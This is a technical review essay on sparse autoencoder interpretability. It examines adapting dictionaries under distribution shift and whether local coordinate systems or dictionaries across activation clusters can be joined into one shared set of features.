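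Lim and colleagues think the rotation hurts because it disturbs the pairing between the encoder's features and the decoder's atoms. This is likely, because the old and new subspaces are nearly perpendicular in this experiment. Every possible T therefore moves the atoms a long way, and even the T that moves them least matches old atoms to new directions rather arbitrarily.

The rotation preserves the inner products between the atoms' projections onto the explainer subspace, but that doesn't help the model's later layers, whose weights are still fitted to the old directions. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a different method. Its guarantees apply to readouts newly fitted to the reconstruction and don't imply that the model's own frozen weights can use it.

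Truncation probably does damage too. D_rot keeps only r coordinates of each atom, so with r = 32 it discards 736 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. This would explain why the rotation alone worked for the GPT-2 SAE, where r was 512. Measuring nComp after projecting the atoms onto the old explainer subspace, without rotating them, would show how much of the loss comes from truncation.

The refit can repair this only for atoms that fire on its sample. On Edgar, the best setting for the GPT-2 transcoder was r = 4, so any of the transcoder's 24,576 atoms that don't fire on the 2,048 sampled activations end up in the same four-dimensional subspace. If a concept missing from the sample comes up later, its atom will have lost most of what distinguished it from the others.

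### A dictionary can have a gap and lack nothing

These dictionaries have 32 times as many atoms as the activations have dimensions, so they can easily span the whole space. The explainer subspace only shows where the atoms are concentrated, but the theory treats a dictionary as if it could reconstruct only what lies in that subspace.

A dictionary for the two-dimensional data could have four unit atoms, at 30, −30, 150 and −150 degrees. Their total squared length is 3 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, so with r = 1 the explainer subspace is horizontal. After the data rotate by 30 degrees, the gap is 0.707 and the projection loss is 1.75, as before. But the dictionary already has an atom along the new active direction, and a non-negative combination of at most two atoms reconstructs any point in the plane exactly, so the actual reconstruction error can be 0.

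GAE's rotation would make this dictionary much worse. It closes the gap by putting all four atoms on the line at 30 degrees, two pointing each way. If the frozen encoder supplies the original exact codes, the average squared error rises from 0 to 1.32. A refit with small penalties would reverse this increase by moving the atoms back, but that would also reopen the gap. The same pattern appears in the HaluEval experiment.

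Measurements on the real SAEs suggest that this problem occurs in practice. With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31, and the GPT-2 SAE has a gap of 9.76 on text like its training data and 10.98 on Edgar. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's activation space would typically have a gap of about 10.8. The explainer subspace therefore matches the active subspace rather poorly even without a shift, which breaks the assumption that links the first proposition to real dictionaries. The gap on FineWeb is 9.75, so that shift didn't widen it. The transcoders fit the theory better. GPT-2's transcoder has a gap of 5.89 on text like its training data and 9.79 on Edgar.

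Lim and colleagues also report that the explainer accounts for over 99% of the projection loss on Edgar and HaluEval, and that no choice of subspace could remove the rest. But for the Pythia SAE, the share is also about 99% on familiar text. This high share mostly reflects how poorly 64 of the dictionary's directions substitute for the whole dictionary.

Other experiments also show that SAEs can reconstruct activations well without well-placed atoms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs did so even when their atoms had to stay within about 37 degrees of random starting directions. But having atoms that span the space isn't enough to cope with a shift. When Gupte and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 atoms on Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, the widest one deteriorated most as the model changed. This probably happens because the encoder no longer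 finds a good sparse code.

### What a frozen encoder misses

GAE can't correct an encoder that misses features in the new data. Suppose an SAE has learned only the prose atoms d₁ and d₂, and the new data are program activations such as 2d₃ + 5d₄ and 5d₃ + 2d₄. The rotation moves both atoms into the plane of d₃ and d₄, and the gap falls from 2, its maximum, to 0. But the encoder still detects only d₁ and d₂, so both activations get the code (0, 0), and any decoder gives them the same output. The refit can only set the offset to the average program activation, which the decoder then returns for every program activation.

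GAE may therefore work best when the directions of familiar features have shifted somewhat in the new text, and worst when the text introduces new concepts. SAE Boost is better suited to new concepts because it adds atoms with their own encoder. A new decoder also can't correct an encoder that activates features absent from the input, as the encoders did in the artificial tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

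### Does an adapted atom keep its label?

Because the encoder is frozen, a label that describes when an atom fires is as accurate as it was before adaptation. Such a label may not be very accurate on new inputs, as Karmacharya and colleagues found with images. Adaptation does change the atom's effect on later layers.

The refit can also change an atom's meaning by accident. Suppose d₁ fires on code comments, where the activation is 3d₁ + 5d₄, and neither direction is present elsewhere in the sample. If the SAE has no atom for d₄, the regression reconstructs these activations exactly by replacing d₁ with d₁ + 1.67d₄. The new atom is 59 degrees from the old one and mostly represents d₄, which happened to occur with d₁ in this sample. Someone who edited this atom to change what its label describes would mainly change d₄.

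Lim and colleagues' main example is more encouraging. They take a prompt after which GPT-2 predicts "American" and measure each feature's direct effect on a candidate word. This effect is the feature's coefficient times the dot product of its atom with the word's output vector. They subtract the average effect on unrelated words from the average effect on nationalities. Adaptation raised this difference from −0.55 to 1.39 for the top three features together. However, they chose these three features by their effect after adaptation, which favours GAE.

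A fairer test selects three features for each of three concepts using only the original dictionary and familiar text, then measures them on unseen HaluEval prompts:

| Concept | Original | Rotation alone | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| First name | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.72 |
| Profession | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.27 |

The effects became only 2 to 8% stronger, and the rotation alone weakened all of them. In 93 to 96% of cases, a feature's effect had the same direction before and after adaptation. Most of these nine features therefore kept their roles, but Lim and colleagues had chosen them for their clear effects on common kinds of words. Labels are more likely to fail for rarer features, because the refit has few or no examples of them.

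## Whether local dictionaries can be joined into one

GAE gives each new dataset its own decoder, and other methods give each region or expert its own atoms. Someone who has labelled a feature in one of these dictionaries will want to find the same feature in another. Two papers seem to disagree about whether this is possible. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) describes a layer by many local coordinate systems and measures how badly they fit together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that all inputs draw on one set of features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of it.

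Javidnia's results and those of Peng and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Javidnia's main scores compare local PCA coordinates, which can differ between regions even when one sparse dictionary fits every region exactly. Peng and colleagues found many features that persist when the training data changes, but also many that don't, and they worked with a different kind of model.

### An atlas of clusters

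Javidnia collected about 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B as it processed encyclopedia articles, web pages and program code, and sorted them into 128 clusters. PCA gives each cluster u a basis B_u of 32 directions in the model's 3,072-dimensional activation space. The coordinates of an activation x in that cluster are z_u = B_uᵀx. Together the clusters form an atlas, much as many flat maps can cover a globe.

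The first possible obstacle lies inside a single cluster. Javidnia calls it jamming, and it amounts to local overload, with more active atoms than the model has room to keep apart. The overload index is

J = (average effective number of active atoms) / (effective number of sensitive directions)

The numerator of J is the effective number of active atoms in a code z, ‖z‖₁²/‖z‖₂², which equals n when n coefficients are equal and the rest are zero. For the denominator, Javidnia measures how the model's loss responds to small changes in the code and counts the independent directions in that response. With eight equally active atoms and four equally sensitive directions, J is 8/4 = 2.

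Atoms have to overlap when there are more of them than dimensions. For k unit vectors in r dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different vectors add up to at least k²/r − k. For eight atoms in four dimensions, the sum over the 56 pairs is at least 8, so the root-mean-square cosine is at least about 0.38. Javidnia weights each pair by how strongly the loss links the two atoms and derives a lower bound on the weighted overlap.

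Javidnia fitted a sparse dictionary of 256 atoms to each of 40 clusters. The lower bound on overlap between atoms was above zero in 35 of the clusters, so some overlap was unavoidable in those. But two overlapping atoms do little harm if they are rarely active together, and the bound doesn't account for this. The index J predicted the measured overlap in Llama (correlation 0.63) but not in Qwen 2.5 3B (0.03) or Gemma 2 2B (−0.08). Even a cluster whose atoms must overlap could still share all of them with its neighbours.

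### Mismatch between neighbouring clusters

To compare two neighbouring clusters u and v, Javidnia takes the activations near their boundary, those whose two nearest centres are u and v. There are two ways to translate u's coordinates into v's. One uses the data, by fitting a regression from z_u to z_v on the boundary activations and keeping the nearest rotation, Q. The other uses only the bases, and takes the nearest rotation to B_vᵀB_u, called P. (Both may include reflections.) The mismatch score is

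‖Q − P‖ / (2√k)

where k is the number of coordinates, here 32. A score of 0 means that the two translations agree. If they differ by the same angle θ in every direction, the score is sin(θ/2).

This is a mismatch relative to a chosen matching rule, P, as Javidnia acknowledges. Some algebra shows what the score responds to. Write a boundary activation as x = B_u z_u + r, where r is everything that u's 32 directions leave out. Ignoring a small regularization term, the regression matrix is

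B_vᵀB_u + B_vᵀG

where G is the matrix that best predicts r from z_u. If the leftover r is uncorrelated with the coordinates, G is zero and Q equals P exactly, however different the two clusters are. So the score measures how the omitted part of the activation varies with the included part. It can be zero for clusters with quite different directions.

The mismatch can also be large when a single dictionary works. Suppose each cluster keeps one direction, (1, 0) for u and (0.5, 0.87) for v. Their dot product is positive, so P is +1. Suppose also that the boundary activations are positive multiples of (1, −1). The activation (1, −1) has coordinate 1 in u and −0.37 in v, so Q is −1 and the mismatch is 1, the maximum. But a single dictionary with atoms along (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (1, −1) can reconstruct each of these activations using one active atom.

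The omitted part is probably large in real models. Ten local directions missed most of the variation within Shafran and colleagues' regions, and 32 would most likely still miss much of it.

### Holonomy

Even if coordinates can be translated between neighbouring clusters, the translations may be inconsistent around a loop. Suppose clusters A, B and C each have two coordinates, and translating from A to B rotates a vector by 10 degrees, from B to C by 20, and from C back to A by 30. A vector carried around the loop comes back rotated by 60 degrees, and this rotation is called the loop's holonomy.

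Choosing new axes can't remove this 60-degree rotation. Turning B's axes by 10 degrees and C's by 30 makes the first two translations trivial, but the last one then becomes a rotation of the full 60 degrees. If the last rotation had been −30 degrees, the same change of axes would have made all three trivial, and the clusters could have shared one coordinate system. Javidnia uses this to compute holonomy efficiently, by choosing enough links to connect all the clusters without forming a loop and setting the axes so that those links are trivial. The translation left on each other link is then the holonomy of the loop that link closes.

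For a loop whose total effect is a matrix h, the score is

‖h − I‖ / √(2k)

The score ranges from 0 to √2, not from 0 to 1 as Javidnia states. If h = −I, then h − I = −2I, which has length 2√k, so the score is 2√k/√(2k) = √2. The square of the score is 1 minus the average cosine of the rotation angles in h. The 60-degree loop scores 0.71, and a loop that turns everything by 90 degrees already scores 1.

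A more serious problem is what goes into h. For each link from u to v, Javidnia computes PᵀQ, which translates from u to v with the data and back to u with the bases. The method then multiplies these round trips around the loop, rather than the translations themselves. Each round trip is a rotation of one cluster's own coordinates, so the product combines rotations written in different clusters' axes.

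The result then depends on arbitrary choices, because PCA doesn't determine the sign of a direction. If the three round trips are rotations by 10, 20 and 30 degrees, reversing one axis in the third cluster turns 30 degrees into −30, and the total drops from 60 degrees to 0 with no change in the data. Multiplying the translations Q would avoid this, because reversing an axis changes two successive translations and the changes cancel. Javidnia's proof that the score doesn't depend on the local axes assumes matrices that map one cluster's coordinates to the next cluster's, and PᵀQ isn't such a matrix.

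### The measurements

The table gives each of Javidnia's scores and the rotation that would produce it if the rotation were the same in every direction. The last row gives the theoretical prediction for unrelated rotations.

| Model and bases | Median mismatch | As a rotation | Mean holonomy | As a rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.21 | 24° | 0.55 | 46° |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.24 | 28° | 0.69 | 58° |
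| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 20° | 0.55 | 45° |
| Llama 3.2 3B, random bases | 0.64 | 80° | 1.00 | 90° |
| Unrelated rotations | 0.71 | 90° | 1.00 | 90° |

In the random-basis control, Javidnia kept the clusters and activations but replaced each PCA basis with 32 random directions. Mean holonomy rose to 1.002, almost exactly the value for unrelated rotations, and the highest value for any loop was 1.045, above the stated maximum. The control shows that the PCA bases of neighbouring clusters fit together far better than chance, but not that the remaining disagreement rules out a shared dictionary.

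A more useful control would be to run the same analysis on artificial activations built from one known dictionary. If those also scored around 0.55, the Llama result would not be evidence against a global dictionary.

The holonomy may also contain little information beyond the mismatches. In Llama, the mean mismatch corresponds to an average cosine of 0.92 per link. If the errors on successive links are unrelated, the average cosines multiply, giving 0.71 after four links or 0.65 after five. The measured holonomy corresponds to 0.69, so accumulated errors alone would produce about this much holonomy in loops of four or five links. Comparing each loop's score with its length would test this.

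Mean holonomy was fairly robust to the settings, staying between 0.54 and 0.58 when Javidnia used 64 to 256 clusters and 16 or 32 directions. It varied more with depth, from 0.67 at layer 4 to 0.43 at layer 12. In a test of stability under resampling, a single link has a mismatch of about 0.70, which doesn't fit with the reported maximum of 0.37 across all 173 links.

Many links may not have a meaningful rotation, because two neighbouring clusters can share only some of their 32 directions. The nearest rotation still pairs up all 32. Removing links where some direction shrank to almost nothing when mapped between clusters lowered the mean holonomy from 0.55 to 0.46, but left only 17 of the original 84 loops.

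Javidnia also acknowledges that the translations are linear, that the holonomy doesn't prove anything about the topology of the underlying space, and that there are no tests on practical tasks. For distribution shift, the most important gap is that the results don't separate prose from code. The clusters come from both, so it would be natural to compare mismatches between prose and code clusters with those among prose clusters.

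### One set of atomic features

Peng and colleagues start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. They postulate that there is one matrix A of M unit-length atoms such that, for every input x,

f(x) = Az(x)

where f(x) is the model's representation and the code z(x) is non-negative with at most K active atoms. They also require ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some γ > 0 and every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Two different codes with K active atoms differ in at most 2K places, so this guarantees that they never give the same representation.

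Their first theorem says when this dictionary is unique. Suppose another dictionary also represents every input exactly and satisfies the same condition on its atoms. It must be A, apart from the order of the atoms, if any of these holds:

- it has M atoms and at most K active at once
- it has fewer than K active at once
- it has fewer than M atoms and fewer than 2K active at once

So a smaller dictionary is possible only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many active atoms.

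The theorem requires every set of K atoms to occur together, with strengths varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. The four-atom example does not meet this condition, because prose atoms never occur with code atoms. Any two directions in the prose plane that enclose d₁ and d₂ would work as well as d₁ and d₂ do. Real text will also lack many combinations. No finite collection of texts can satisfy the condition for K above 1, so it is an idealisation.

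In practice, SAEs are too small to hold every atom and reconstruct activations only approximately. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let p_i be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m atoms recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

for a constant C that doesn't depend on m or M. It then contains an atom close to a_i that is active on nearly the same inputs. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the dictionary recovers more atoms, starting with the most common.

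This result requires the dictionary to allow K active atoms, the same number as the true dictionary, and to have an error within a constant factor of the best possible. Every input must have exactly K active atoms, and their strengths must span the range from 0 to 1 without being concentrated in a small part of it. No atom may be active every time another one is, since a dictionary could then merge the two.

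The guarantee is very weak. If atom frequencies fall as 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows in proportion to √m, so making the dictionary 32 times as large, from 4,096 to 131,072 atoms, multiplies that number by less than six. The constant C is a bigger problem. For K = 32, the proof gives a C above 10²⁹⁰⁰, so the inequality can hold only if the omitted atoms almost never occur. The theorem gives a reason to expect common features to recur, but only experiments can provide evidence that they do. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

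### Which features survive a new size or new data

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on about 90 million of these vectors. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and each atom could be matched at most once.

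Of the atoms in the SAEs of size 4,096, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs. For Gemini, they also trained some SAEs again from a different random seed:

| SAE size | Matched in a second run of the same size | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At size 32,768, nearly half of the atoms have no match even when only the seed changes, so most of the failures to persist there may have nothing to do with size. The atoms that persist tend to be the most frequently active, as the recovery principle predicts.

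To vary the training data, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five collections. One was the full set, two came from splitting most of it into datasets with and without Wikipedia content, and two came from splitting those same datasets at random. Between SAEs trained on different collections, 26 to 59% of atoms matched. For PCA, at most 15% of directions matched, and the median was 1%.

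PCA is an easy baseline to beat because directions with nearly equal variance are sensitive to small changes in the data. The seed comparison is more informative. It gave 87.0% at 4,096 atoms and 54.5% at 32,768, so the figure for 16,384 is probably between the two. If so, the best pairs of collections may match almost as well as two runs on the same data, while the worst pairs match much less well.

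The test is also lenient. It counts two atoms as shared at a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, even though about half of one atom's squared length is then orthogonal to the other. The collections it compares are also fairly similar. They are mostly questions, answers and passages for search, some pairs contain the same datasets, and no pair compares prose with program code. The results therefore don't show how many atoms would still be shared under the larger shifts that motivate local dictionaries.

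A dictionary that is too small can make features look local. Peng and colleagues embedded single words and looked in each SAE for the atom that best detects words starting with "a". In Gemini's smallest SAE, this atom was active on 88 to 99% of words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 atoms, the best atom was active on only 24 to 39% of these words, and each of the three groups had its own atom. With 131,072 atoms, a single atom for "a" was again active on 93 to 98% of them, and the three groups also had their own atoms.

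The proposed explanation is that the middle-sized SAE saves space by merging the general feature with each specific one. Someone who saw only that SAE might conclude that the letter "a" has a different representation in each context. The general feature also stayed intact in smaller SAEs that could use as many active atoms as the largest SAEs.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Three clusters in a plane are enough to show that both accounts can be right about the same activations. Suppose the activations in clusters A, B and C vary along lines at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and each cluster's PCA basis is the unit vector along its line:

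b_A = (1, 0), b_B = (0.5, 0.87), b_C = (−0.5, 0.87)

With a single coordinate, a translation either keeps the sign or reverses it, depending on the sign of the dot product. The dot product is 0.5 from A to B and from B to C, so the sign stays the same. From C to A it is −0.5, so the sign reverses. A coordinate of 1 carried around the loop therefore comes back as −1, whichever signs the three vectors are given. Here h = −I and the score is √2.

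But if the activations are positive multiples of the three vectors, a dictionary with those vectors as atoms reconstructs every activation exactly, using one active atom each time. This works even though the local coordinates can't merge into a single coordinate, because a different atom is active in each cluster. Holonomy therefore rules out one small coordinate system for all clusters, which is a much stronger requirement than one overcomplete dictionary.

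Peng and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion, since PCA directions mostly changed between collections while many SAE atoms did not. The parallel isn't exact, because they match PCA directions one by one, whereas Javidnia allows any rotation of a cluster's 32 directions.

Javidnia's clusters could provide a direct test of whether local dictionaries share features. The study fits sparse dictionaries to 40 of the clusters but uses them only to measure overload. The test would match the dictionaries' atoms between clusters, with a second run on the same cluster as the baseline. If far fewer atoms matched between clusters than between runs, even for features common in both clusters, that would be evidence against a single set of atoms.

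The evidence for a single set is incomplete too. A model might represent common features along fixed directions and give rarer ones a different direction in each context. If so, SAEs trained on different data would share many atoms, mostly common ones, and disagree on the rest. Peng and colleagues found this pattern. They also leave tests on the residual stream to future work.

### Shared directions with local strengths

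An intermediate possibility is that all contexts share the same directions and differ only in how much each direction matters. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, built a method on this idea and tested it on seven open language models. For each of 1,400 sentences, they had a language model write about 24 paraphrases and 21 edits that change the meaning, such as replacing "dolphins" with "whales". They then subtracted each sentence's activation from those of its variants.

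They then learned 256 atoms that reconstruct the changes in meaning, with 32 active at a time, while responding as little as possible to paraphrases. In the local version, the dictionary for a sentence s is

D_s = D · diag(1 + r_s)

where a small network computes the adjustments r_s, each between −1 and 1, from the sentence's activation. Each atom can shrink to nothing or double in length, but it can't turn. Since D_s z equals D applied to the rescaled coefficients, this is still one fixed dictionary. That context changes only the strengths is therefore an assumption of the method, and the experiments can only show how well it works.

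Ahtesham and Zhong measure selectivity, the squared response to changes in meaning divided by the squared response to paraphrases. On new variants of sentences from training, local strengths raised it in all seven models. On sentences that were not in the training set, they lowered it in all seven. Three of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Training sentences, shared strengths | Training sentences, local strengths | New sentences, shared strengths | New sentences, local strengths |
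|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.29 | 1.43 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.85 | 2.01 | 1.68 | 1.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.67 | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.13 |

The network that sets the strengths seems to have partly memorised its training sentences. Local strengths still improved reconstruction slightly on new sentences, but they made it harder to match a paraphrase to its original by comparing atom responses. In Mistral, the original ranked first 37% of the time with local strengths and 46% with shared ones, because local strengths put the two texts' responses on different scales. Dividing the responses by the known factors 1 + r_s would put them on a common scale, so dictionaries that differ only in strength are easy to join.

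The shared directions are only partly reproducible. Across five training runs with the same starting directions, matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 to 0.77, depending on the model. Between 24% and 47% of matched atoms had a similarity of 0.9 or higher. Runs with different starting directions would probably agree less.

Ahtesham and Zhong also let the directions change with context, by adding a low-rank adjustment to the dictionary. This made reconstruction much worse. In Mistral, the cosine similarity between true and reconstructed changes in meaning fell from 0.70 to 0.26 or lower. They note that this doesn't rule out directions that depend on context.

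The failure probably comes from the training. One of the two versions can set its adjustment to zero and recover the shared dictionary, so its best solution on the training data can't be worse than the shared dictionary. Yet on held-out data it was worse at both reconstructing changes in meaning and ignoring paraphrases. A fairer test would start from the trained shared dictionary, penalise changes of direction, and check whether small rotations improve reconstruction on new sentences.
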